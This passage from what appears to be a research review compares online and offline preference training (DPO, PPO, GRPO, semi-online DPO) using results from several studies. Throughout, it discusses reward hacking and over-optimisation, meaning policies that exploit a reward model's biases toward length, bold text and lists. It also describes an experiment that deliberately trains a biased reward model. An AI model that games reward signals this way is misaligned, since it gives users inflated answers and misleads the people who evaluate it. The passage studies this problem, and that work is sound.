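Training estimates the second term from the policy's fresh responses but takes all its preference labels from the fixed dataset. HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO on Reddit summaries, and it also did better on chat benchmarks. Some of the benefit of online training therefore requires no new labels, because samples from the policy are enough to measure how far it has drifted.

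This account fits the shuffling experiment better than it first appears to. Tang and colleagues tested whether a more varied dataset would help, but even a varied dataset can't penalise what the policy currently writes, as the fresh pairs in online IPO do.

Song and colleagues present their result as the reason that online methods are less prone to reward hacking in practice, but their proof covers only failures that come from gaps in the data, and it assumes that the labels reflect the true reward. If raters favour long answers, a reward model can learn that preference even from data with excellent coverage, and online training will then push the model towards longer answers.

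### When the reward model or the policy is too simple

Error can also come from a network that cannot represent the right answer, however much data it sees. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse the case of unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They compare DPO with the two-stage approach of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it, and they measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

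| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either may win |

If only the reward model is too simple, two-stage training loses information that DPO would have kept. If only the policy is too simple, two-stage training learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO instead fits the same limited model to the preferences, which may not give the highest reward. Online DPO can still fall short of two-stage training in this case, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the true objective.

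DPO and two-stage training do equally well when the policy and reward model are both too simple in matching ways, and online DPO can beat them both. The two match when every reward model corresponds to a policy's implicit reward. This case is relevant because developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same base model. InstructGPT instead paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and a gap of that size would make an inadequate reward model more likely.

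With limited data, a separate reward model can do better than DPO even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, because its training distorts the reward's simple structure. A reward model restricted to a few features can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features, ten of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions equal 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. A more practical estimator, which penalises the total size of the weights, gives about 0.03.

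If raters reward length, the same efficiency would presumably help a reward model learn that bias, because length is a single feature and the method learns quickly from a few features.

### PPO against DPO

PPO and DPO differ in both the reward and the data, so direct comparisons are harder to interpret. The best known from 2024 is by Xu and colleagues, who worked on improving PPO's implementation and found that it did better than DPO. According to Song and colleagues, Xu and colleagues argued that PPO rules out many undesirable policies that the DPO loss allows, and constructed a case in which DPO chooses a response that PPO would never write. Song and colleagues object that this construction lets the learned reward be wrong by any amount, and prove a similar failure for bounded rewards.

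Online data doesn't always help, however. Tajwar and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Tang and colleagues, found no clear gain in some cases, such as when the offline data already includes the kinds of responses that the reward model rates highest, which leaves the policy little to discover by exploring.

Dai and colleagues, who developed the online method BSPO, make the strongest claim for DPO. They argue that the over-optimisation they study can't occur under DPO, because DPO never uses a reward model to score responses outside its training data. In their view, DPO's problem is overfitting to a fixed dataset. They also compared the trained policies directly, and the table gives the win rates of DPO and of DPO with an added supervised loss.

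| | Against Alpaca-7B before training | Against PPO | Against BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 70.6% | 66.6% | 29.7% |

DPO clearly beat PPO, but this PPO run had no KL penalty and had over-optimised badly. The table therefore shows that DPO is safer than PPO without a KL penalty, but not how it would compare with a KL-penalised run or an earlier PPO checkpoint. DPO lost about three-quarters of its comparisons with BSPO, a form of PPO that discourages unfamiliar responses.

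PPO also did poorly in a more realistic test, in which Dai and colleagues trained policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and had GPT-4o judge them. PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158, while BSPO won 57.5% and then 61.5%. PPO had gained almost nothing even by step 79, so it was probably a weak baseline rather than a good run that went on too long.

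### Formatting biases under online and offline training

A policy can exploit formatting as well as length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred a response with bold text to the same response without it 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. For lists the figure was 75.8%. They then tested whether online or offline training amplifies such biases more.

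The researchers deliberately trained a biased reward model. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those containing the formatting they wanted to study. They then added pairs in which the responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always labelled as preferred. Bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data and list pairs 1.4%. The resulting reward model scored the bold version higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 51% without the added pairs.

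The policies started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. For offline DPO, this model wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds and had the latest policy write the responses for each round. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of formatting and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

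| | Bold | Lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit a reward model's biases more efficiently than offline methods do. Their results for bold text strongly support this, but for lists, PPO was only two points above offline DPO, and offline training also produced most of the increase.

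The online policies also had much higher win rates, so they may have exploited the biases more because they had optimised the reward further. After its first round, iterative DPO had trained on a third as many pairs as offline DPO, and its formatting and win rate (20.7%) were similar to the offline policy's. At that point, online training had no more bias for the same measured gain. Later rounds increased both the bias and the measured gain. Some of the later gain may not be real, because the judge favours bold text and lists, and AlpacaEval's adjustment corrects only for length.

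Two other details limit the comparison. The researchers updated the reference policy before each new round, which let iterative DPO move further from the original model than a fixed reference would have. They also used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for DPO and initially 0.01 for PPO. Because the results are not plotted against KL, the effect of fresh data is hard to separate from that of a weaker KL constraint.

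Ordinary offline DPO doesn't amplify every preference in its labels. *BA-DPO* (2026) examined MultiPref, a preference dataset whose labels favour markdown and length almost equally, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99. At these log-odds, an answer with either feature wins about 73% of otherwise even comparisons. DPO increased length but changed the use of markdown by less than the variation between random seeds. An 8-billion-parameter model used markdown in 56.0% of answers before training and 56.7% after.

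Correcting for length could still shift the bias to another feature. When the researchers trained with R-DPO at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and markdown use rose to 70%. Lamparth and colleagues' concern about reward bias substitution therefore seems to apply to offline methods as well as to GRPO.

### How definitions change the answer

Much of the disagreement comes from using "over-optimisation" for different problems. Dai and colleagues use it to mean exploiting a separate reward model's errors on new responses, which offline DPO by definition cannot do. But offline methods can over-optimise in the sense that further training lowers true quality, as Tang, Rafailov and their colleagues all found.

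Zhang and colleagues compare bias in policies at the end of training, when the online ones have usually learned more of both good and bad behaviour. That comparison may be useful to a developer choosing a final model, but it doesn't show whether online training creates more bias for a given improvement. Results from the first round of iterative DPO suggest that it may not.

The word "offline" is just as ambiguous. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the starting model generated the offline pairs and an explicit reward model labelled them. The offline policy could therefore absorb the reward model's biases, but it could not find new errors in it during training. Other offline datasets contain people's judgements of responses from unrelated models. Zhao and colleagues point out that these responses can teach a model things it wouldn't yet reliably write, whereas training on its own responses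 corrects the mistakes it actually makes. An offline method may do worse than an online one in one setting because its data are fixed, and in another because the data came from a model other than the one being trained.

### Semi-online training

Developers can generate new training responses at intervals, an option between using one fixed dataset and generating a new one at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training one and generating responses with the other. Every $s$ steps, they copied the trained model's weights to the model generating the responses. Setting $s = 1$ gives fully online training, and never copying the weights gives offline training on the starting model's responses.

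The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a correct response and an incorrect one. The experiments also trained GRPO on both tasks, without dividing by response length. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and two chat scores with GPT-4o as the judge.

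| | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copied every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, copied every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copied every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model in every column but trailed all the other methods, especially on AlpacaEval, where the gap was about 19 to 23 points. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well overall, so fresh responses seem to matter more here than a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Slightly out-of-date responses worked nearly as well as new ones, just as light shuffling had done little harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Updating the model that writes the responses every 100 steps was enough for mathematics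 but made training too unstable for chat, where 100 steps meant about three passes through the prompts.

In semi-online training, many machines can generate the responses for the next several steps in parallel. A developer who chose DPO to avoid the cost of online training may therefore get most of the benefit of online training at a lower cost.

The higher scores came with a loss of accuracy in mathematics. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat alone, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this loss, reaching 57.3%, and raised the Arena-Hard score from 50.4 to 57.1. The fall shows that optimising a chat reward can damage another skill. They did not report the same test for offline DPO, so it does not show that online training does more damage.

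Online and semi-online training also made the mathematics policies less varied. The average entropy of the next token, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability across possible tokens, fell sharply in every run except the offline one. But the offline measurement used responses from the unchanged starting model, so it would have missed any fall in the trained policy's entropy.

The study gives good evidence about peak performance, since the researchers chose the best checkpoint from each run using a validation score. It gives less evidence about over-optimisation, because they didn't compare methods at equal KL and selecting the best checkpoint hides any later decline.

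### Which method lengthens answers more?

Few studies report answer lengths for online and offline policies trained on the same data. Tang and colleagues report no lengths, and Zhang and colleagues report none for their trained policies. Dai and colleagues plot lengths for the reinforcement learning methods but not for DPO. In their plots, answers from PPO without a KL penalty approached the maximum generation length, while answers from PPO with the penalty were shorter.

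Lanchantin and colleagues come closest, but they describe the change in length without giving averages. Answers in their chat experiments generally grew longer during online and semi-online training, which they attribute to the reward model's preference for long responses. To limit the effect, they chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the large AlpacaEval lead of online and semi-online training over offline DPO, particularly since that benchmark also adjusts for length.

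Online training can also make answers shorter. In some of the mathematics runs, online DPO collapsed to very short responses and its accuracy fell. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more likely to be correct, so the preferred responses tended to be shorter, and the policy then wrote even shorter solutions for the next set of pairs. Regularly updating the reference model prevented the collapse, and lengths rose gradually instead. Offline DPO can't create this feedback loop because the responses in its dataset don't change, but it can still overshoot the lengths in that data.

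Separate studies have found that answers roughly double in length under both PPO and DPO, but the models, data and length limits differed too much for a fair comparison. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* gives lengths for both online and offline training, but its GRPO run included a length penalty. Its shorter GRPO answers therefore show that online training can control length, not that it does so by default. Tang and colleagues' design would suit this comparison well because it used the same loss and labels for both kinds of training. The only further measurement needed is the number of tokens in each answer.
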